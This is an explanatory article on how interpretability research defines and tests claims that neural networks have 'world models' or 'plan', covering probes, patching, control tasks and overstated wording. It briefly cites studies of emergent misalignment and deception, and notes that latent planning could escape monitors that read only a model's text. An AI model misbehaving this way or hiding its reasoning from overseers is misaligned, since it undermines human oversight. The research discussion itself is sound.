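# Elastic definitions of "world model" and "planning" in neural network research

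## What do researchers mean when they say that a network has a world model or that it plans?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, using millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows, so researchers in a field called interpretability examine the network's internals to work it out. Two claims from this field have become common well outside it. The first is that a network "has a world model", which roughly means that it holds an internal picture of whatever its data describe. The second is that a network "plans", which roughly means that something about the future shapes its present computation.

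Researchers use each phrase for several findings, some much stronger than others. A network may contain information about the position of every piece on a game board without using it, or it may use that information but be unable to work out what the board would look like after a given move. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) set out to define "world model" in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, partly because they had watched heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

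### Tools for looking inside a network

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, has such a list at every layer for every token position. Sometimes a single activation is informative. Li and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Alec Radford and colleagues examined a network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. The activation of one neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased or annoyed.

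More often the information is spread over many activations, and researchers find it with a probe, a small model, usually linear, that they train to predict some property from the activations. For each possible answer *k*, a linear probe computes a score *w<sub>k</sub>* · *g*, where *g* is the list of activations and *w<sub>k</sub>* is a list of learned weights, and it picks the answer with the highest score. If the answer is a number, the probe needs only one weighted sum. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that language models represent geography in this linear form, so a probe can predict a town's location from the activations its name produces. The location is then *decodable*, but this doesn't show whether the network uses it.

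Researchers test a network by intervening, which means changing its activations during a run and observing how the output changes. Radford's group found that the network wrote negative text when they held its sentiment neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. Three kinds of intervention recur in this literature: activation patching, which copies in activations from a run on a different input; ablation, which removes a component, often by setting it to zero; and steering, which adds or subtracts a chosen direction.

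A feature is a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) finds features with transcoders. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that reproduces the output of one block of the model using a list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero on any given input. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature. People name it after the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely, so the name is an interpretation and can be wrong. When the language model Qwen-3 14B processes "Someone who handles financial records is", a feature labeled *accountant* is active at the word "is", and the model continues with "an".

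### From Craik's small-scale model to language models

The idea of a world model predates computer science. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, which lets it try out alternatives before acting. By a model he meant a physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that its output rises and falls with the tide. Craik's account included both a correspondence between inner and outer structure and the use of that correspondence to test actions. Much of the present confusion comes from later authors keeping only one of the two.

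Early AI researchers built world models by hand. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s that answered questions about a simulated table of blocks. By the late 1980s, it reports, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on the approach, declaring that "the world is its own best model".

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward by trial and error, the term acquired an exact meaning. A world model there predicts the next state from the current state *s<sub>t</sub>* and an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, usually as a probability *p*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub> | *s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*), and often predicts the reward as well. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, from the start of the 1990s, described agents that learn such a model and use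 it to practise on imagined steps. In a maze of 6 by 9 cells, an agent that took 100 imagined steps for every real one generally found the best route by its fourth trip, while agents without imagined steps learned far more slowly.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, brought the idea to modern neural networks. Their agent for a car-racing game had three parts. The first was a network that compressed each video frame into 32 numbers. The second was a network that predicted the next compressed frame from the current one, the action and its own memory. The third was a controller with only 867 parameters, which chose the steering from the compressed frame and the second network's memory. The agent averaged 632 points without the predictive network and 906 with it, just over the 900 that counted as solving the game. In a second game, they trained the controller entirely inside a simulation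 generated by the predictive network, then moved it to the real game.

In all of these systems, an engineer built the world model and could point to it. Claims about language models instead hold that a network trained only to predict text has developed a world model that no one designed. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, quotes OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever saying of a network that learns to predict the next word that "it is learning a world model". She contrasts his view with that of researchers who attribute the same abilities to approximate retrieval from memorised text. Because these networks have no module labelled as a world model, whether they contain one depends on how the term is defined.

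### Three senses of "world model", and two neighbours

Li and colleagues define the weakest of the senses that matter here. Let *w* be the state of the world, α(*w*) the data the network receives about it, and *f*<sub>1</sub> the network's computation up to some layer. The network contains a world model φ(*w*), a simplified description of the world, if some function *g* from a simple family fixed in advance satisfies

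*g*(*f*<sub>1</sub>(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*),

at least to a good approximation. In practice *g* is a probe. This is the *decodable-state* sense. (Li and colleagues add conditions against trivial cases, such as a description that an equally simple probe could have read straight from the input.) A well-known example is a network trained on move lists from the board game Othello, from whose activations a probe can recover the board.

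The *causal-state* sense also requires the network to use the decoded state to produce its output. The sentiment neuron meets this requirement because changing the neuron changes the tone of the text. Li and colleagues require the state to determine only some varying aspect of the output, since requiring it to determine the whole output would be unrealistic for a large language model.

In the *dynamics* sense, a world model is an internal representation of how the state changes that can be run forward under different actions. The term has the same meaning in reinforcement learning, but here the model is inside the network. Li and colleagues deliberately exclude this sense and say that criteria for it would be an important extension.

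Mitchell relays a comparison from Jacob Andreas of MIT that helps distinguish these senses of "world model". A map of the solar system shows the order of the planets. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows their relative positions tomorrow. Only a gravitational simulator can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. A decodable state corresponds to the map. The dynamics sense requires something closer to the simulator, because an orrery can show only one motion.

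Two other uses of the term do not refer to a network's internal state. Many researchers call video generators world models. According to *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotics work, the chip maker NVIDIA defines a world model as one that learns an environment's dynamics and generates videos of it. The survey contrasts this with Danijar Hafner's line of work, where the model predicts compressed representations from actions. Others judge by behaviour alone and say a system has a world model if its outputs fit the rules of the world. Li and colleagues object that a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly, and that calling the table a model of the game is not useful.

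Attempts to settle on one definition have so far produced more of them. In February 2025 *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) complained that the term "lacks a precise definition", and in November 2026 *WorldFoundry* (2026) still described the lack of a precise, shared foundation as a fundamental obstacle. In between, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, set the narrow reinforcement learning meaning beside a much broader one, a general-purpose simulator that supports causal and counterfactual reasoning. Two definitions from the same year show how far apart the proposals are:

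- For Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, a world model is "a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state, or dynamics".
- For the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, it is "a compression modeling of the state transition processes of the physical world".

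The "or" in Zhu's definition allows a static map to count as a world model. The Shanghai definition does not, because it requires the model to compress the transitions, and its wording may not count a board game as a world at all. The Othello network therefore has a world model according to Zhu and to Li and colleagues, but the result they rely on would not meet the Shanghai definition.

Researchers who define "world model" differently also judge success differently. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that a vision researcher may grade a world model on how realistic its frames look, while a reinforcement learning researcher asks whether it improves performance on a task, so their reports of progress cannot be compared. Even the textbook formula, which uses probabilities for transitions, observations and rewards, does not settle what counts as a world model. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) starts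 from this formula but notes that many tasks satisfy it formally without serving the purpose of a world model.

### What "planning" covers

"Planning" also has an established meaning in reinforcement learning, and it is broader than the everyday one. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, uses the word for any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Sutton's maze agent planned in this sense whenever it practised on simulated steps, even if it then chose its moves without looking ahead.

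Claims about planning inside a trained network usually concern the moment of decision, and researchers use "planning" for three different things that might happen then. The first is *anticipation*, which means carrying information about a later output before producing it. Hanna and Ameisen think this falls far short of planning. For example, a probe could predict many future tokens from a network that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that network does no planning. They require a representation of a later word that causes the network both to produce that word and to write a context in which it fits. On their evidence, the *accountant* feature qualifies because it also pushes the model towards "an". This is the second kind, *goal-conditioned computation*, in which a represented goal shapes the steps that lead to it without any comparison of alternatives.

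*Look-ahead* means working out the consequences of possible future actions and using them to choose the present one. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require look-ahead for planning. They say an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by the result when it acts. Look-ahead that compares several alternatives is *search*.

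Recent papers on language models use different criteria for planning. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use two. A "planning-compatible representation" is one from which a probe can decode the coming rhyme word much better than from other positions, which amounts to anticipation. A "causally active planning site" is a place where patching redirects the output to another rhyme, whether or not the words in between change to fit it. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, do require the words in between to change. Subtracting the feature must alter the next token and at least one later token before the target, and must remove the target itself. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, call planning a broad term and measure two aspects of it: how far ahead the computation reaches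 and whether it keeps several continuations open.

Any of these findings can also vary in degree, and it helps to ask four things about each:

- Time horizon. The information may concern the next word or the end of a document. *Accountant* lies one word beyond the article it affects.
- Specificity. The topic of a coming paragraph is a much vaguer thing to represent than its last word.
- Options. The network may represent one outcome or several, and representing several is still short of comparing them.
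- Dependency. In Sokoban, the puzzle game that Bush and colleagues use, a box pushed into the wrong place can make the level unsolvable, so the order of moves matters. Choosing between "a" and "an" involves a single step.

The planning discussed here is *latent planning*, which occurs in a model's activations. Language models also write plans out, as numbered steps or in the running commentary known as chain of thought. Nobody disputes that these written plans exist, but they may not match the model's underlying computation. Latent planning interests safety researchers because people who monitor only a model's text would miss it.

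### Which senses imply which

| If a study establishes | it also follows that | but it does not follow that |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | nothing about the inside | the network has a world model in any internal sense (the tic-tac-toe table) |
| Decodable state | nothing further | the network uses the state; later layers may read only other activations |
| Causal state | the state is decodable | the network can predict how the state will change (the sentiment neuron) |
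| Dynamics | the network represents some kind of state | a simple probe can decode that state, or the network looks ahead |
| Anticipation | nothing further | a goal shapes the steps before it (0, 2, 4, 6) |
| Goal-conditioned computation | the network anticipates the goal | it works out consequences or weighs alternatives (*accountant* and "an") |
| Look-ahead | the network predicts the results of the actions it considers, which is the dynamics sense in a limited form | it compares several alternatives, or has a separate module for prediction |
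| Search | the network looks ahead | its predictions hold outside the situations tested |

Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent illustrates both halves of the dynamics row. Its predictive network is a world model by the oldest technical definition in the field. Yet Li and colleagues note that such a system need not contain a world model in their sense, because a simple function of its activations may not yield an intelligible description of the track. The agent also did not look ahead when it drove. Ha and Schmidhuber say that it did not need to roll out hypothetical futures, since the controller could act directly on the predictive network's memory.

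## How does a loose definition let almost any result count as support?

If researchers don't define "planning" before the results come in, they can test a claim that a network plans against several meanings, from anticipation to search, and the network would probably pass some of those tests anyway. Supporters of the claim can describe a modest success in words that suggest a bigger one, and if a test fails, they can reply that they only meant something modest. The ambiguity does little harm when readers know which meaning is intended, because they can still judge the evidence.

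### Several chances to succeed

Suppose a network has no world model in any sense, and researchers run four tests on it, each for a different sense of the term. Each test wrongly gives a positive result 20% of the time, and the errors are independent. All four tests then come out negative, as they should, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The probability of at least one false positive is

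1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.59.

Suppose researchers run four independent tests on a network that has no world model, and each test has a 20% chance of wrongly finding one. If one positive result is enough to say that the network "has a world model", there is a 59% chance that they will reach that conclusion.

Real tests are rarely independent. Researchers often run them on the same network with the same data, so the errors tend to coincide. If they coincided completely, the chance of at least one false positive would fall back to 20%. But researchers also have more than four options, since they can choose the layer, the token position, the kind of probe and the threshold for success. With ten independent tests, the chance would be 89%.

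Scoring choices alone can make a large difference. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a neighbouring field, which studies AI misbehaviour that people describe in human terms, such as deception. The example concerns emergent misalignment, where training a model on narrow data makes it misbehave much more widely. The researchers scored the same model answers several times, changing which language model acted as judge and whether an answer exactly on the threshold counted. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

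The same field also has terms that cover more than one test. Gupta and colleagues point to two benchmarks for "situational awareness", roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. One sets the model tasks on a Linux computer, and the other mostly asks it questions. A model could do well on only one of them, and someone reading a headline about its situational awareness could not tell which.

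### Results that would have turned up anyway

Even a single test with a fixed meaning can be nearly worthless. What matters is how much more likely the result is if the mechanism exists than if it doesn't. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a network plans. A test then gives a positive result, which had a probability of 0.95 if the network plans and 0.90 if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that it plans is

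(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51.

Under a loose definition of planning, 95% of networks that plan might pass a test, but so might 90% of networks that don't. If the probability that a network plans starts at 50%, one pass raises it to only about 51%, and it would take 41 independent results of this kind to reach 90%. If only 20% of networks that don't plan passed, a single result would raise the probability from 50% to 83%.

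By the same rule, a success is weaker evidence when there were several chances to get one. Suppose each of the four tests above comes out positive 80% of the time when the network has a world model in all four senses and 20% of the time when it has none, with independent results. A success on one test named in advance would raise a 50% belief to 80%. Learning only that at least one of the four succeeded would raise it to 63%, because at least one success was likely even without a world model.

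How likely a result is without the mechanism depends on what else could produce it. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, asked whether GPT-4 did better than its predecessors at planning problems because it could plan or because it retrieved approximate answers from a larger training corpus. A better score is likely under both explanations, so we can't tell from the score alone which is right. Kambhampati was concerned with plans written as text, but researchers who look inside networks face the same difficulty.

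Sometimes researchers can measure what happens without the proposed mechanism. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences and found that 5.88% of its coherent answers scored as misaligned. A 6% rate after training on malicious data would therefore be very little evidence that the malicious content caused the misalignment. For probes, the equivalent is a control that measures how well the same probe performs when there is nothing relevant to find.

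### Names that carry more than the result

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) complained about programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his advice to rename the main loop "G0034" and see whether anyone believes it implements some part of understanding.

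His advice works well on interpretability results. With the names removed, Hanna and Ameisen's finding about the word "accountant" is that feature 0034 is active at the word "is" and makes the model more likely to write both "an" and "accountant". The result is still interesting, and it is now easier to ask what else the feature would have to do for the process to count as planning.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe three habits that "world model" and "planning" can all illustrate:

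- Suggestive definitions, where a technical term borrows an everyday word and gets its connotations without anyone having to argue for them.
- Overloading, where researchers use a term with an exact technical meaning loosely. They give "generative model" as an example. "World model" already had an exact meaning in reinforcement learning before people applied it to activations.
- Suitcase words, Marvin Minsky's name for words that pack several meanings together. Two papers can seem to disagree while discussing different things.

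Lipton and Steinhardt include their own papers among the offenders, and they accept that a suggestive name can usefully inspire research if its users qualify it properly. They worry mainly that researchers can hide a lack of progress by giving an unsolved problem's name to an easier one. For example, "reading comprehension" once named a grand challenge of AI but came to mean making accurate predictions on particular datasets.

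One defence of these words is that they are shorthand and specialists know what they mean. Mitchell replies that the shorthand misleads the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think. Her evidence is a set of quotations, such as an AlphaGo researcher's remark that the program "thought it would win", which show that experts talk this way but not how much it changes what they believe.

The Othello finding is a clearer case of people making broader claims about a result as they retell it. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who called the finding a "compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models" and used it to support his belief that they understand the world "to some extent". Ng acknowledged that there is no agreed test of understanding. He still inferred understanding from a board that a probe can decode, and he generalized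 from a small network that had seen only Othello moves to large language models in general.

Gupta and Pruthi criticize that inference, but they also overstate the finding in their own summary. They say that decoding the board suggests that the network maintains "an internal simulation of game states and transitions", although the probe gives evidence only about the states.

### Measuring the gap between wording and method

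To measure how common such stretching is, researchers need a way to grade both evidence and wording. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which sorts causal questions into three rungs. Evidence from one rung cannot by itself establish a claim on the next. The paper illustrates the ladder with a language model that refuses harmful requests.

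| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often it refuses? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it will work against new ways of tricking the model |
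| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, would a certain change have made it refuse? | The change would have caused refusal in that run | The same is true of other prompts |

In Pearl's notation, the first rung compares *p*(*y* | *h*) with *p*(*y*), where *y* is whether the model refuses and *h* is its activations. The second compares *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h*′)) with *p*(*y*), where "do" means that a researcher sets the activations to *h*′ instead of waiting for inputs that happen to produce that value. The two comparisons can give different results because an earlier layer might contain some other concept that affects both *h* and the refusal, so that *h* predicts refusal without causing it.

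In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues applied the ladder to 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers published from 2021 to 2026. They rated each claim by the highest rung its method could reach and, separately, by the rung its wording implied. They counted probing as association, and patching, ablation and steering as intervention. They took "is decodable" to imply association, "mediates" to imply intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" to imply the top rung.

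Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5%) were worded more strongly than their method supported. The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for the other 23 (12.4% of the total). In a typical one-rung gap, a paper described a patching result as "the circuit" for some behaviour. In a typical two-rung gap, it reported a probe's success as proof that the model "encodes" something. The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the pattern.

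These figures are less reliable than they look, partly because language models did most of the rating. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main set of ratings under human supervision. Seven models, including Opus again with a fixed prompt, then rated every claim independently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording, which was below the team's preset minimum of 0.6. The share of claims rated as having a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. Excluding 12 gaps that rested only on conventional phrases lowered the main figure from 53.5% to 47.0%.

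The raters also ignored hedges, so they put "may encode" on the same rung as "encodes". The study's instructions to the raters put "encodes" on the top rung, but its checklist for other researchers puts "X encodes Y" on the bottom one. By the checklist's standard, a probing result reported with that verb has no gap.

Most of the gaps lie between the upper two rungs, which are hard to separate for a neural network. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, which looks very much like answering a counterfactual question, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient the same illness twice. Joshi and colleagues say that a true counterfactual also requires a statement of what stays fixed, and they list when patching amounts to one as an open question. Their study is good evidence that readers can often take the wording of interpretability papers more strongly than the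 methods allow, but Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

The ladder also doesn't rule out every loose use of "world model." It ranks studies by how well they connect activations to outputs, so it separates the decodable-state sense from the causal-state sense, but it doesn't separate either from the dynamics sense. A researcher could patch a board position, report the causal effect on the next move without overstating it, and still be wrong to call the position a simulation of the game.

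### Retreating after a negative result

Suppose a team announces that a network trained on chess games has a world model of chess, and readers take this to mean that the network can work out where a move leads. Other researchers then find that the network often gets the position wrong after unusual moves. The team can reply that it claimed only that the position is decodable in ordinary games. Narrowing a claim after a bad result is normal in science, but it becomes an evasion if the team returns to the broader meaning once the criticism stops.

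Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named this pattern the motte-and-bailey doctrine after a type of medieval castle. The bailey is the pleasant courtyard where people want to live, and the motte is the fortified mound to which they retreat under attack. Shackel used the term to accuse postmodernist philosophers of dishonesty. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, describe a similar pattern in AI that need not involve any intent to deceive. When a technical term also has a rich everyday meaning, that meaning attracts attention, and people who use the term can fall back on the technical meaning when someone objects. One of their examples is a well-known paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which left open whether the network was actually "reasoning" even though its title said that the method "elicits reasoning".

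If a claim can be kept in this way after every negative result, positive results don't support it either. Before a test, a person's belief should equal the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the example with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, a positive result has a 92.5% chance and would raise belief from 50% to 51.4%. A negative result has a 7.5% chance and would lower it to 33.3%. The weighted average is 50%, which matches the starting belief. If the claim's supporters would stay at 50% after a negative result, they have to stay there after a positive one too.

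A supporter can also keep the definition and change what counts as a state of the world. Gupta and Pruthi explore this with a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter, in which someone builds a computer out of dominoes that spring back up after falling. To test whether 641 is prime, the operator puts 641 dominoes in an input line and tips the first. A signal runs down one stretch of dominoes if the machine finds a divisor and down another if it finds none. If someone asks why a certain domino in the divisor stretch never fell, an observer who tracks every domino can answer only that its neighbours never fell either, though the useful explanation is that 641 is prime.

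Gupta and Pruthi conclude that tracking objects and their movements is not enough for human-like understanding. They expect a defender of world models to reply that "641 is prime" could be one of the states. They object that if states can contain any abstraction, a defender can account for every failure by adding another state, and no observation could count against the theory. Whatever the defender put into the states then explains the behaviour.

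They object to the idea that a world model amounts to understanding, but their objection also applies to claims about what a network contains. Li and colleagues' definition requires a probe to recover some simplified description of the world, φ(*w*). If researchers can search through many descriptions and report the one that worked, they get several chances to succeed, as in the first example above. The objection applies when researchers choose the states after seeing the result, not to abstract states in themselves. Someone who says in advance that a network represents whether a number is prime has made a risky prediction, because a probe trained on some numbers could fail on others.

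### Denials can stretch too

A sceptic can use the same flexibility to argue that a network has no world model. Suppose a network has a world model in all four senses, and each of four independent tests wrongly comes out negative 20% of the time. At least one test will come out negative 59% of the time, so a sceptic who treats any negative result as decisive will usually reach the wrong conclusion.

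More often, sceptics accept a result and ask for a stronger one. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) grants that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can internalise game states and geographical coordinates, but calls them "often reactive rather than truly predictive". This may well be right, and the paper cites studies in which language models fail at tracking states and at causal reasoning over several steps. But those failures are evidence against world models in the dynamics sense, not against the finding that states can be decoded from the network. Someone who concludes from them that language models have no world models has switched from the decodable-state definition to the dynamics one.

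Some people may not accept a system as a world model even if it was built as one. Zidan and colleagues note that a small model may not seem general enough to qualify, even if it supports effective planning.

Under some definitions, whether a network counts as a world model is decided before anyone runs an experiment. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) says that world models differ from language models because they take an action as an input and predict the state that follows, a property they have "by construction rather than by emergence". A network that only predicts text lacks that input, so it fails the definition whatever probing or patching experiments find in its activations. The same paper notes that a model with the right construction may still learn spurious correlations if its training data are purely observational. Such a model would be wrong about what actions cause but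 would still count as a world model.

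## Does reading the state of the world out of a network show that it has a world model?

A successful probe shows that a network has a world model in the decodable-state sense, but we may learn very little about the network from it. A probe has its own weights, often thousands, and the information it finds may have been just as easy to read from the network's input.

### Fitting random labels

Suppose researchers record 4,096 activations, the number in one layer of the language model Llama-2-7B, for each of 1,000 inputs, and label each input +1 or −1 by coin toss. A linear probe can reproduce every label. Its weights *w* must satisfy *w* · *g<sub>i</sub>* = *y<sub>i</sub>* for each input *i*, where *g<sub>i</sub>* is the list of activations and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the label. This gives 1,000 equations in 4,096 unknowns, which have a solution as long as no input's activations are a weighted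 sum of the others'.

Cover's function-counting theorem, which *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) restates, gives the general count. Take *N* points in *d* dimensions that are in general position, meaning that no *d* or fewer of them are linearly dependent. The number of two-way labellings that a linear probe can fit is

C(*N*, *d*) = 2 × [ (*N*−1 choose 0) + (*N*−1 choose 1) + … + (*N*−1 choose *d*−1) ].

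When *N* is no larger than *d*, this count is 2<sup>*N*</sup>, which is every possible labelling. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) notes that the share falls to one half when *N* = 2*d*, which is 8,192 inputs for 4,096 activations.

A perfect fit on the 1,000 training inputs is therefore not evidence that the network represents the labels. The useful measure is the probe's accuracy on inputs it did not train on, which would be about 50% for coin-toss labels. The same applies to probes that predict a number. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trained probes to read the year from lists of numbers representing words like "1950". Once the probe used as many numbers per word as there were training words, its training error vanished, while its error on new words peaked.

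Even a high score on held-out data is hard to interpret without a baseline. If 80% of the squares on a board are empty, a probe that always answers "empty" scores 80%.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

A probe can score well on held-out sentences by memorising a label for each word, because it saw most of those words in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a control task while probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag fixed wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They call the gap between the probe's scores on the real task and the control task *selectivity*.

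| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task, but it could also learn random tags almost as well as real ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this one. In real English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task its random tag never changes, so memorising each word's tag is the best strategy only for the control task. Selectivity is useful for choosing between probes, but it doesn't measure how much of a score comes from the network.

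Another control applies the same probe to a network with the same design but random weights. Random weights scramble the input but often leave most of its information intact. When Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word vectors but left the layers above them untrained, a linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. The trained layer had much higher selectivity (31.4 against 20.6), which suggests that the probe relied less on recognising individual words when it was applied to that layer.

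A probe sometimes scores almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that builds molecules. The probe's score for drug-likeness was 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with an untrained one, and the scores for other chemical properties differed by no more than 0.036. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so training had achieved something that these probes didn't detect. *Inside the Loop* (2026) reports the opposite for networks that had to take several hops through a permutation, where each item points to another. Probes on an untrained network came within 0.008 of chance, so whatever they read from the trained networks came from training.

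*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this comparison should be routine. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the people's emotions. The paper gets a similar result by probing for the sentiment of film reviews in a language model with random weights. It reports that comparing results with those from a randomised network eliminates some false discoveries from probing and makes other effects much smaller, but calls passing this test a low bar.

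### The full definition

Li and colleagues turn these concerns into conditions on what counts as a world model, and illustrate their definition with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world *W* is the living room, and an observation function α, here a camera, turns it into input data *X*. The network *f* turns *X* into an output *Y*, the motor commands. To examine the network's internal activations, researchers split it at some layer, so that *f*<sub>1</sub> computes the activations *Z* from *X* and *f*<sub>2</sub> computes *Y* from *Z*.

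The proposed world model *M* is a simplified description of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. One function, φ<sub>1</sub>, simplifies the real room to the floor plan. Another, the readout *g*, recovers the floor plan from the activations. The network contains the world model if both routes from the world to the floor plan give the same answer:

φ<sub>1</sub> = *g* ∘ *f*<sub>1</sub> ∘ α,

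where ∘ means that the function on the right acts first. Like *g*, φ<sub>1</sub> must come from a class of simple functions that researchers fix in advance. If φ<sub>1</sub> could be anything, they could pick any readout and define the "world model" as whatever came out. If *g* could be anything, it could do all the work, for example by reconstructing a chess position from activations that merely copied the list of moves.

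They then add conditions, some to exclude trivial cases and others to describe how the network uses the model:

- A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function *h* of the input gives the same result, so that *h* = *g* ∘ *f*<sub>1</sub> has no solution. This excludes a network that only passes on what anyone could have read from its input. Where the input and the activations differ greatly in size, Li and colleagues suggest comparing the network with a random function as well.
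- It is *emergent* if no simple function *h* of the output recovers it, so that *h* ∘ *f*<sub>2</sub> = *g* has no solution. A network trained to label sentiment has to represent sentiment, and finding it there is no surprise.
- It is *causal* if it determines some aspect *A* of the output. If *h* now extracts *A* from the output, there must be a function φ<sub>2</sub> from *M* to *A* with *h* ∘ *f*<sub>2</sub> = φ<sub>2</sub> ∘ *g*, and *A* must vary. This excludes a state held in activations that the later layers ignore.
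- It is *causally complete* if it determines the whole output, so that φ<sub>2</sub> ∘ *g* = *f*<sub>2</sub>. This excludes a model that explains only one aspect of what the network does. Li and colleagues think that networks trained on modular arithmetic (adding numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock) may meet this condition.
- It is *local* if the equations hold only for some states of the world. This condition loosens the definition, but it also stops researchers from treating a result about one narrow kind of text as a result about everything a language model reads.

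The causal equation could hold on ordinary inputs through correlation alone. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing it on activations that ordinary inputs don't produce, which researchers can create by intervening.

### The sentiment neuron, condition by condition

The sentiment neuron comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). In Li and colleagues' terms, the world is the reviewers and their feelings, and α is the process of writing and collecting reviews. The input is the text, the output is the next character, and *Z* is a list of 4,096 activations. *M* is the writer's sentiment, φ<sub>1</sub> is the label a human reader would give, and *g* selects one activation.

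The basic equation holds to a good approximation. Radford and colleagues classified 92.30% of film reviews correctly with one threshold on that activation, and using all 4,096 activations raised this only to 92.88%.

Whether the model was *learned* depends on which functions of the input we count as equally simple. Since *g* picks out one activation, the strict equivalent would pick out one character of the review, which can't reveal the writer's sentiment. But an earlier classifier that used only short word sequences from the text had reached 91.87%. On a large set of Yelp reviews, a linear classifier using counts of such sequences scored 95.64%, slightly better than the 95.22% from all of the network's activations. So sentiment was almost as easy to decode from the text as from the network. Interestingly, the network had concentrated sentiment in one activation without training on sentiment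 labels.

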